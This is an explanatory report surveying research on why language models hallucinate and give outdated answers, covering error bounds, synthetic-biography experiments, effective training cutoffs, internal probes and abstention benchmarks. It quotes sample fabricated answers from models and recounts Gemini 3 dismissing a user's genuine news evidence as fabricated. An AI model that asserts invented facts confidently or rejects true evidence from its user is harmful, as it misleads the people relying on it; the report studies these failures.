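Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is consistent with the theorem because it is badly calibrated. It abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text, so $\delta$ is large and the minimum error rate can fall to zero.

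Further training can also make a real model guess less, as Gemini 4 Argon's caution on AA-Omniscience suggests. Many other models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing.

The theorem also does not show that a model would make errors if its training data contained every fact many times, because the once-seen share and the minimum error rate would then both be close to zero. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training data are large enough compared with the number of statements they leave out. Another version avoids this with a stronger assumption about how probable the unseen statements are.

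### Errors about facts that are in the data

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training data include it. One reason is that the model may be too limited to use that data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before "her" or "his" are "out of", so a trigram model has no information about which pronoun should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it will get the pronoun wrong at least half the time, however often the sentences appear in its training data.

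Modern models use much more of the preceding text, but they have limits too. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Newer facts would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 with this question.

A model's size also limits how much it retains. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models of increasing size on facts from a database, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They counted only hallucinations for which a correct answer appeared word for word in that data. To keep the rate at 5 per cent or less, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. Complete data would therefore not prevent wrong answers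 in a model trained in the usual way, though a large enough model could get close to preventing them.

### People the model has never seen

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented biographies for 64,000 people with unique names. Each biography gives a date and place of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a current location. They picked these details at random, so that none could be worked out from the others, and kept each person's location and employer fixed.

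Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small model, with 44 million parameters (weights), on biographies that stated these facts in varied wording. With the standard settings, the model was trained on about 32 biographies of each person. They tested it on each person with sentence patterns they had not used for that person in training, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating a passage.

The model learned in three stages. It first learned which answers were common, such as which cities appeared. It then made no visible progress for a while. Finally, it began to connect particular people with their own details.

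The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. For these people, a model can do no better than spread its probability over all the possible answers, for example by giving about 1 per cent to each of the 100 subjects of study. During the first two stages, the model did roughly that for everyone. Soon after it began to learn about individuals, it started making confident predictions about the unseen people as well. These were usually wrong, and its score fell below what an even spread would have achieved.

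Kalai and Vempala's theorem alone doesn't explain this result. With about 32 biographies per person, almost nobody appears exactly once, so the theorem would predict almost no errors on people drawn from the same population, but the strangers came from outside it. Users also often ask real models about things that were not in the training data, such as the Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above their minimum when questions differ from the training text in this way.

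The model assigned lower probabilities to its answers about people who were absent from its training data than to its answers about people who appeared in it. This suggests that the probabilities contain some information about whether a person was in the training data, which could help to detect invented answers.

In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on data about 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as everyone else. The model was reliable on the celebrities but got only about half of the details right for the rest, even though the data were complete, true and current. The less famous people had appeared about 11 times each on average. Further training on people the model had already seen raised its accuracy on this group to nearly 70 per cent.

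When the researchers continued training the 64,000-person model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people dropped sharply within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped but didn't prevent the initial drop. Updating a model's weights can therefore cause new errors about facts that have not changed.

These experiments may not carry over fully to large models. The three stages of learning also appeared in versions with up to 400 million parameters, but today's chatbots are far larger. Zucchet and colleagues describe their work on strangers as preliminary. Their biographies also never say that a detail is unknown, so the model had no examples of abstaining to learn from. Real training text includes some such examples, and developers can add more. Still, earlier research found that small models trained on similar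 biographies store and recall facts much as large ones do, which suggests the results have some relevance to large models.

### Testing large models in artificial worlds

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in worlds where a program can check every answer. The worlds are simple grids with objects and doors, chess positions, and records of commands run on a Linux computer. The models get the relevant facts in the prompt, and some of the worlds change as events unfold. *HalluWorld* therefore tests reading and reasoning, and shows whether models make things up when the information in front of them is current. Its results are little evidence of how well models recall facts from their weights.

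The chess questions come closest to a complete and unchanging world. The rules are fixed, and for most questions, such as whether one piece can capture another, the model is given the whole board. To stop models from relying on familiar openings, the researchers usually played 14 random legal moves before asking. On questions about the current board, GPT-5.5 made no errors when it could reason before answering, but it got 47 per cent wrong when it couldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 got 23 per cent wrong even with reasoning. The models that reasoned were also allowed many more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But GPT-5.5 was given the same board both times, so a lack of information can't explain the difference.

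Other questions couldn't be answered from the prompt, so the correct response was that the model couldn't tell. GPT-5.5 almost never got these wrong in the grid worlds, but on the Linux records, which are long and messy, it gave a definite answer to 23 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.6, again with reasoning, did so for 39 per cent, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for 73 per cent. A language model wrote the Linux questions, so some may be flawed, but the same models did much better on Linux questions whose answers were in the record. GPT-5.5 got only about 1 per cent of the simplest of those wrong.

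More reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. On the unanswerable Linux questions, GPT-5.5 did best with its "high" reasoning setting, at 84 per cent correct, but its low, medium and extra-high settings did worse than no reasoning.

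## Outdated answers: how they arise and how they differ from invented ones

Unlike the invented people in Zucchet and colleagues' biographies, real people change jobs, and a model trained before a change may keep naming the previous office-holder. Other outdated answers were already wrong when training ended, probably because the data contained many more copies of the old fact than of the new one.

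### Old copies in new training data

Most of a model's training data may be much older than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's "effective cutoff" for a particular source as the date that the model's knowledge of that source reflects. For Wikipedia, this is the date of the version that the model predicts best.

They measured prediction with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens,

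$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff. This method works without access to the training data but requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

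For three older families of open models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, the stated and effective cutoffs agreed. Their training data contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and they best predicted the version from that month, as measured by perplexity. The training data of RedPajama, a newer model, included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

RedPajama's training data are public, so the researchers could look for the cause. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy the articles. The developers of another model, FalconRW, left out every page from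 Wikipedia's site, but the training data still included copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites. The model's effective cutoff was around January 2020.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses pages that are almost the same. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in one dataset that differed only in their spacing. Each remaining copy of an old page gives the outdated version more weight in training.

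Comparing the two versions of Pythia, one trained on the original data and the other on data without duplicates, comes close to an experiment. Removing the duplicates also removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Making a model larger does not help, as Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had the same effective cutoff.

The same imbalance probably affects individual facts. A football coach who led a club for six years appears in six years of match reports, while a successor appointed a month before the cutoff appears in hardly any. Zucchet and colleagues' small model was much more reliable on people who appeared often in its data, so the old coach's name would probably be easier to recall.

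Perplexity is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it mostly reflects wording. Two versions of an article written four years apart may share most of their sentences. A model can therefore predict the 2019 version best and still answer many questions about 2022 correctly.

### One model, several cutoffs

Other tests give later dates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the perplexity test on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019.

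They also tried a test based on grammar. They gave the model phrases such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable is the model's implied current year. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 2022, or April 2023 when the prompt included a month. Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the stated cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity test. Llama's training data clearly contained enough recent text to affect its choice of tense, even though the Wikipedia articles it predicted best were more than four years old.

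For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach, asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died (8 January 2024). They then used a statistical test to find the event date after which the answers became sharply worse. For Grok 4, this was late 2024, which matches the cutoff of November 2024 given by its developer, xAI. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a stated cutoff of July 2024, became much less accurate on events after September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find its cutoff.

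Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell in two steps as the events became more recent. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of newer text.

Comparing the models makes that explanation less convincing. At least eleven models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, show a drop dated to 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training at the same time. The web data they share may have become sparser after that, or the questions may have become harder. Grok 4 shows no drop in February 2023, which is some evidence that the questions did not get harder, though a model that knows more might answer them anyway.

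Knowledge may also fade over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It describes each model's accuracy with a curve that starts flat, falls in a straight line, and flattens again at a lower level. A gradual fall would make sense because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so events just before a cutoff have had the least coverage.

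A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes one such case and estimates that the difference may be as much as a few months. The release date is a safer limit on how recent a model's knowledge can be, as long as the developer does not change the weights or add newer information to the model's instructions.

### When the old answer is the default

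A model may give an outdated answer even when its training data contain the newer one. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, and asked models about each in three ways. They judged the answers by what was true in 2023, when the models' training data ended, so later events could not make an answer wrong.

The two base models tested, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, gave the current answer only 4 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the other 15 per cent they named someone or something that had never held the title. For the Winter Olympics, for example, PyeongChang would count as an older answer, because the 2022 Games took place in Beijing.

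Base models are trained to continue text, which helps explain the result. The words "the most recent Winter Olympics" refer to PyeongChang in articles from 2019 and to Sochi in articles from 2015. The prompt gives no date, so it does little to favour the latest answer. After further training as assistants, the same models declined to answer 54 per cent of the questions and invented answers to only 5 per cent.

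*ViAdminShift* (2026) found a similar problem in much stronger models. It tests knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged some local units into others. Most models that had learned about a change still gave the old answer when the question didn't mention the reform, but gave the new one when it did. The old answers were outdated, but they were also failures to recall newer information the models had learned.

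For one group of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no date. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so between 6 and 70 per cent of the time. When their instructions included a date later than the reform, the range fell to between 0 and 38 per cent. The researchers suggest that old text about the former units may outweigh the new text, but they did not examine training data.

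An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that the model's data are too old. Newer data would help if the model lacks the new fact, but if it already has the fact, a clearer question might be enough.

### Sorting answers by who held the post

To study outdated and invented answers separately, researchers need to know every answer that was ever correct. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *The Geometry of Forgetting*, built a dataset for this purpose from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. For each fact, it lists who held the position and when. The questions are about particular years from 2010 to 2026.

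The researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and stated cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They compared every answer with the list of holders and defined five main outcomes. Their examples come from Llama 2 7B, the model with the September 2022 cutoff.

| Name in the paper | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
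| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale-recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

The correct holder took over before the cutoff in the first two rows and after it in the other three.

The paper uses "stale-recall" more narrowly than this report does, only for answers naming people who had already left their posts before the cutoff. Thomas Tuchel had left Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) by September 2022, so the model's answer was already out of date at the cutoff. Tom Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania at the cutoff, so his name is the kind of outdated answer people usually have in mind. This report counts both answers as stale recall.

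"Confabulation" has a fourth meaning here. It means that the correct holder took over after the cutoff and the model's answer matches no recorded holder. The answer need not be an invented name. Bilić is presumably Slaven Bilić, a real Croatian football coach, and the model may have connected him with the wrong Croatian club. An answer would also be counted as confabulation if Wikidata had left out a real holder or the matching software failed to recognise a name.

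### Outdated names were the minority

The paper is mainly about what happens inside the models, but it also counts how often each kind of answer occurred. The table gives the totals across all six models.

| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, holder in place before the cutoff | 2,615 | 12% |
| Anachronism | 1,903 | 9% |
| Other wrong answer, holder in place before the cutoff | 12,473 | 59% |
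| Stale-recall | 454 | 2% |
| Obsolete-current | 396 | 2% |
| Confabulation | 2,139 | 10% |
| Other or excluded | 1,086 | 5% |

When the correct holder took over after the cutoff, the models gave 850 outdated names and 2,139 names that matched no recorded holder. Outdated names made up only about 28 per cent of these errors, even though the training data could not have contained the correct answers.

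The largest group by far is wrong answers about people or companies that were already in place before the cutoff. Most of these errors probably come from missing knowledge or fabrication, but in some cases the model named a real holder and assigned them to the wrong year. Newer data would not directly fix any of these errors.

These proportions would be different for larger models. A model can give an outdated name only if it has learned who held the post before, and small models often haven't learned any holder of an obscure post. Gemma 2 9B, which gave the most correct answers of the six, produced 127 outdated names and 135 that matched no holder. Qwen 2.5 7B, which gave the fewest correct answers, produced 37 outdated names and 226 that matched no holder. Outdated answers may therefore make up a larger share of errors as models learn more, even if the total number of errors falls.

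### Detecting changed facts inside a model

Elbadry and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's internal state shows that a fact has changed since training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these at the start of each answer and fed them to a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

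Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe to give high scores when the correct holder took over after the cutoff. They then tested it on facts that were not in the probe's training data. The language model stayed the same throughout.

They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

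The first probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a probe could do well using only the year in the question, because a question about 2012 can't concern someone who took over after a 2022 cutoff. When the researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95, which is still high.

On average, existing methods for detecting errors or uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.57 on the same task. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that no existing method can detect outdated answers, but this goes too far because the comparison was not a fair test. The existing methods look for wrong or uncertain answers, and these small models also gave wrong answers to most questions about facts that had not changed, so even a perfect error detector would have struggled to pick out the changed facts. A different type of probe that the researchers trained on the same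 labels averaged 0.82, so most of the advantage over existing methods comes from training a detector for this task.

The paper also claims that the signal for change is independent of the signals for correctness and uncertainty. The probes' weights point in nearly perpendicular directions, but this is weak evidence because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Better evidence is that deleting the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. However, when the researchers compared the average activations of each group instead, the direction for change overlapped noticeably with the other two, with a cosine as large as 0.60 (0 means perpendicular, and 1 or −1 means parallel).

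### What the probe may be picking up

The model has no information about events after its training, so the probe must rely on patterns that correlate with change. For example, football clubs replace their coaches far more often than companies change owners, and a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024. A probe that picked up these patterns would make sensible and possibly useful forecasts, but it would not show that the model represents any of its facts as out of date.

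Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing pairs of models with different cutoffs. They asked both models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, and scored each model with its own probe. In the seven pairs reported in the main text, the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time. Five more pairs in the appendix gave similar results, including one with cutoffs only three months apart.

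This result is impressive but not conclusive, because the two models were given the same question but had different probes. The researchers had trained each probe with labels based on its own model's cutoff. If the question is about a coach in 2023, a probe for a model with a 2022 cutoff could learn that such questions often involve a change, while a probe for a model with a 2024 cutoff could learn that they don't. Neither probe would need to detect what information its model has about the coach.

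A useful check would be to train a probe on the newer model's activations with the older model's labels. If it worked equally well, the signal would come mainly from the question. If it failed, there would be a much stronger case that the probe detects something specific to what each model learned.

Another weakness of the labels is that they depend on stated cutoffs. The paper uses December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's answers about news from after March 2023 were much worse. A coach appointed in autumn 2023 would count as in place before the cutoff even if the model had never learned about the appointment.

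### Whether models use the signal

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether that was the case here, Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction associated with outdated answers from the activations of four models and checked whether the models' output changed. They calculated this direction as the difference between the average activations for outdated and correct answers about heads of government, so it is not exactly the direction the probe used.

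Llama 2 gave the same answer in all 300 cases. Gemma 2 2B changed 4 per cent of its answers, Llama 3.1 changed 8 per cent and Mistral changed 9 per cent. The models seem to make little use of the direction when they answer, whatever it represents.

Strengthening the direction had a clearer effect. In all five models, it made the outdated name less likely to win and raised the current holder's score, slightly in some models and substantially in others. But it also lowered the scores of correct answers, and in three models it raised those of past holders. The researchers therefore describe the direction as a measure of competition between possible holders rather than of staleness. Strengthening it would not be a safe way to correct outdated answers, because it could also push a model away from correct ones.

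### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

Users see a confident name whether the answer is outdated or invented. Elbadry and colleagues found that a second probe could usually distinguish answers they classed as stale recall from those they classed as "confabulations", with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 in the six models.

Some of these figures rest on very few examples. Qwen 2.5 produced only 18 stale-recall answers in the whole experiment, so the test set can have included only a few of them. The model's AUROC of 0.89 has a confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.98. The evidence is better for Llama 2, which produced 190 stale-recall answers and had an AUROC of 0.97.

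The probe may also be detecting how familiar the subject is. A model has probably learned the name of at least one former coach of PSG, one of the world's most famous football clubs, but may have learned none for the much less famous NK Lokomotiva. A signal of familiarity would still help to separate outdated answers from invented ones, because recalling an outdated name requires some knowledge of the subject. This explanation would fit Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a small model gave lower probabilities to its answers about people absent from its training data.

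Outdated and invented answers also differ in the model's own probabilities. One way to see this is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible tokens:

$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$

On average, the models were less certain of an outdated name than of a correct one, and least certain when the name matched no holder. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for "confabulations". If the paper uses natural logarithms, these figures correspond to choosing among about 3, 7 and 19 equally likely tokens.

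The overlap is too large for entropy to work well as a filter. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55 per cent of outdated answers, and 31 per cent of all outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Outdated answers still tended to have higher entropy than correct ones, or that second figure would be about 50 per cent. The threshold also caught 45 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of the answers in the group used to set it. High entropy is therefore a weak sign that an answer is outdated and a stronger sign that it is invented. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several answers to the same question, works especially poorly on outdated answers because a model tends to repeat the same old name.

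The paper argues that confidence fails to distinguish outdated names from invented ones because models retrieve both in the same way. To test this, the researchers measured how much one component of each layer, which earlier work links to recalling facts, added to the chosen name's final score. The pattern across layers was similar for the two kinds of answer, with a correlation above 0.81 in every model and an average of 0.94.

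A high correlation means the patterns have a similar shape, but their sizes may still differ. Correct answers may also follow the same pattern, since a model uses the same layers to produce any name. The result is good evidence that these small models, at least, have no separate mechanism for making things up. It is much weaker evidence that outdated and invented answers are the same internally, especially since both entropy and the second probe can partly distinguish them.

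## Questions about events after the training cutoff

If a model with old training data is asked who coaches a football club, it can usually give the name of a previous coach. Many questions about recent events, such as what a court decided last month, have no earlier answer for the model to repeat.

If a model's training data ends before the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature was awarded, the model can abstain when asked who won, or it can invent a winner. An invented answer has two causes, because the model lacks the fact due to the cutoff and then fabricates one. The model can also extrapolate, inferring a likely answer from older facts, or deny that the prize was awarded.

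### New items in an old game

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used the video game Minecraft to count these responses. The game keeps gaining new items, and its wiki has a dated history of every page. The researchers had a language model write 300 questions about facts from wiki pages created after 31 March 2025. They asked 27 models these questions and found no sign that any model had learned the new pages.

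One question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives a horse. The answer is 4, but the wiki has covered the item only since July 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, with nothing to look up, answered 8. Two other models received extracts from older wiki pages, which list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the extracts did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so would give 0 points.

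When the models had no wiki pages, on average 17 per cent of their responses acknowledged a lack of information, 32 per cent denied that the item or feature existed, and roughly half gave an answer. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 0 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 57 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 96 per cent of a small sample.

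Some of the answers were right. GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cutoff is earlier than all the new pages, scored 20 per cent, with half marks for partly correct answers. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to guesses based on the game's older rules. For example, a model might guess that new copper tools accept a certain enchantment because iron tools do. The researchers say that a model should still abstain on such questions, because nothing in its training establishes the answer. That seems a little strict, since a player might welcome the guess if it were labelled as one. But a player can't tell an unqualified guess from a remembered fact, which matters when the score is this low.

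Denials are harder to classify. "Copper horse armour does not exist" was true in early 2025, so a denial partly resembles stale recall. The mistake is to treat an item as nonexistent because it is missing from the training data. The prompt did not include a reminder that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and the researchers have not tested whether one would reduce the denials.

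Thirteen of the models can answer with or without reasoning first. Without wiki pages, turning reasoning on made eight of them significantly less likely to abstain and none significantly more likely. Qwen3 30B-A3B's abstention rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent. The lost abstentions most often became denials, so this result depends on not counting a denial as an abstention.

### Four kinds of gap

Minecraft is a narrow subject, and *DeclineCraft* does not compare new facts with other things that a model doesn't know. Şenol, Bernard and Liu make that comparison in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. Their test, EHQ-3000, has 3,000 questions in four groups of 750:

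- **Invented entities:** people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works that do not exist.
- **Post-cutoff events:** real news about politics, science, sport, economics and world affairs, all from after the models' cutoffs.
- **Obscure true facts:** facts that have a reliable source but that few documents mention.
- **Documents with a value removed:** made-up texts about subjects such as finance or medicine, each with one detail blacked out. The question asks for that detail.

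Fourteen models answered the questions in August 2026, with search and all other tools switched off. The researchers also did not allow reasoning, and they rejected any response if the company running the model reported that the model had used it.

### How the test scores an answer

A program with fixed rules labels each response "abstain", "hedge" (an answer worded as uncertain), "confident correct" or "confident wrong". "Confident" means only that the wording expresses no uncertainty, so a "confident wrong" response is a hallucination in the sense used in this report.

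Let $A$, $H$, $C$ and $W$ be the numbers of responses with these four labels, in that order, and let $n$ be the total. The first two scores are

$\text{EHQ}_1 = \dfrac{A + H}{n} \qquad \text{EHQ}_2 = 1 - \dfrac{W}{n}$

EHQ₁ measures how often the model gives no unqualified answer, and EHQ₂ measures how often it gives no unqualified wrong answer. EHQ₂ is therefore higher by $C/n$, the share of unqualified correct answers. That share is small on this test, so the two scores are almost perfectly correlated across models (0.99).

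The third score measures calibration. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They sorted the unqualified answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

$\text{EHQ}_3 = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{10} \dfrac{n_b}{C + W}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$

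Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$. If a model states 90 per cent confidence in each answer in a band and only 40 per cent of them are right, the gap for that band is 0.5.

The overall score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, is

$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,\text{EHQ}_1 + 0.45\,\text{EHQ}_2 + 0.25\,\text{EHQ}_3$

The researchers chose these weights in advance because they believed an unqualified falsehood does the most harm. Other weights would have been just as legitimate, but when the researchers left out either of the first two scores, no model moved by more than two places.

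### Large differences between models

The overall scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's four Claude models took the first four places. The shares of each kind of response are easier to interpret than the overall score, so the table gives them for seven of the models, calculated from EHQ₁ and EHQ₂. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

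| Model | Abstained or hedged (%) | Correct, unqualified (%) | Wrong, unqualified (%) | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74 | 10 | 16 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86 | 3 | 11 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57 | 10 | 32 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 13 | 50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 9 | 63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 9 | 54 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 7 | 65 | 0.31 |

To check whether poor reading caused the low scores, the researchers put the missing detail back into 259 of the documents and asked again. The models answered 99.2 per cent of these questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right, although it came twelfth out of 14 on the main test.

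Across all the models, 4.8 per cent of responses about post-cutoff events were correct and unqualified, compared with 23.6 per cent for obscure facts. The questions in the other two groups have no correct answers. Some of the 4.8 per cent may be lucky guesses or easy predictions. The low figure suggests that the models lacked most of this information, whereas they evidently knew quite a few of the obscure facts.

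### Models that invent in one kind of gap tend to invent in others

Şenol and colleagues calculated each model's overall score separately for the four groups, then checked whether the same models did well on each. For the first three groups, they largely did:

| Groups compared | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Invented entities and post-cutoff events | 0.95 |
| Invented entities and obscure facts | 0.91 |
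| Post-cutoff events and obscure facts | 0.82 |

A training cutoff can't explain why a model has no information about an institute that never existed, and newer data wouldn't supply the institute's founding date. If the models that make up details about such an institute are mostly the same ones that make up recent news, the cutoff explains why a model doesn't know the news, but not why it makes up an answer.

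The result is not very surprising, because an invented institute and one that opened last month are equally absent from the training data. But denying that the institute exists is correct only if it was invented. A model that rejected every unfamiliar name would never invent details about a fictitious institute, but it would also reject real news. The study's four labels don't separate denials from other responses, so it can't show how often this happened.

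The correlations also rest on only 14 models, which are not independent cases. The four Claude models score far above the rest, which can make a correlation look stronger than it would be among the other ten. Rank correlations, which reduce the influence of extreme scores, are somewhat lower, at 0.76 to 0.89.

Another possibility is that the scores reflect a general reluctance to answer. The first three groups had no matching questions that a model should be able to answer, such as questions about real institutes or events before the cutoff, so a model could look careful by declining nearly everything, as on AA-Omniscience. This would change how to interpret the scores as a measure of a model's quality, but a general tendency to answer or decline would still have little to do with the date of the training data.

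Models' results on the documents with missing values showed no clear relationship with their results on the other groups, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.02. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on the documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on the documents. Noticing that a document lacks a number may be a different skill from noticing that one never learned it. But the correlations are very uncertain, and the models differed least on this group, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

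### How reliable the labels are

The automated labels make the models look worse than human labels do, and show larger differences between models. Two people labelled 560 of the responses without seeing the model names or the program's labels. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when the comparison was just between holding back and answering outright.

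The program was especially poor at recognising hedges, so it understated EHQ₂ by an average of 0.15. The true share of unqualified wrong answers is therefore probably about 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the automated figures. The program also understated restraint less for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerated the Claude models' lead. When the sample was scored with human labels, the four Claude models still took the top four places, and no model moved by more than three places. The sample had only 40 responses from each model, so it supports the rough order of the models but not their exact scores.

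A model can also make something up in a response labelled "abstain". *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, includes a manual check of 64 responses in which models had abstained. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 responses contained something false or invented.

Another limitation is that the models were not allowed to reason before answering, as many current models do. The Minecraft results give no grounds for assuming that reasoning would have made these models more cautious.

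### Supreme Court cases from 2025

*LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes an informal experiment comparing models' answers about recent news with and without search. Its author collected US Supreme Court cases from 2025 and had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 questions about each. According to the article, every model tried without search gave false facts "100% of the time".

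The experiment illustrates the problem well, but that figure is unreliable. Llama also classified the errors, using a prompt that labelled the answer without search the "incorrect answer" and listed five kinds of hallucination, with no option for an answer that contained none. The article doesn't give the number of models or cases.

A language model can easily make up an answer about a recent court case. A case that the Supreme Court decides in 2025 has usually spent years in lower courts, so the model's training data may already cover the parties and the dispute. The model can combine this information with details of earlier judgments to write a plausible account of a ruling issued after its cutoff. Some details in the answer may be right, which makes the invented ones harder to spot.

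### Models that deny the current date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected this, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Its training data contained nothing from 2025, and search was off. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and that it called them fabricated. It accepted the date only after he turned search on, and then wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

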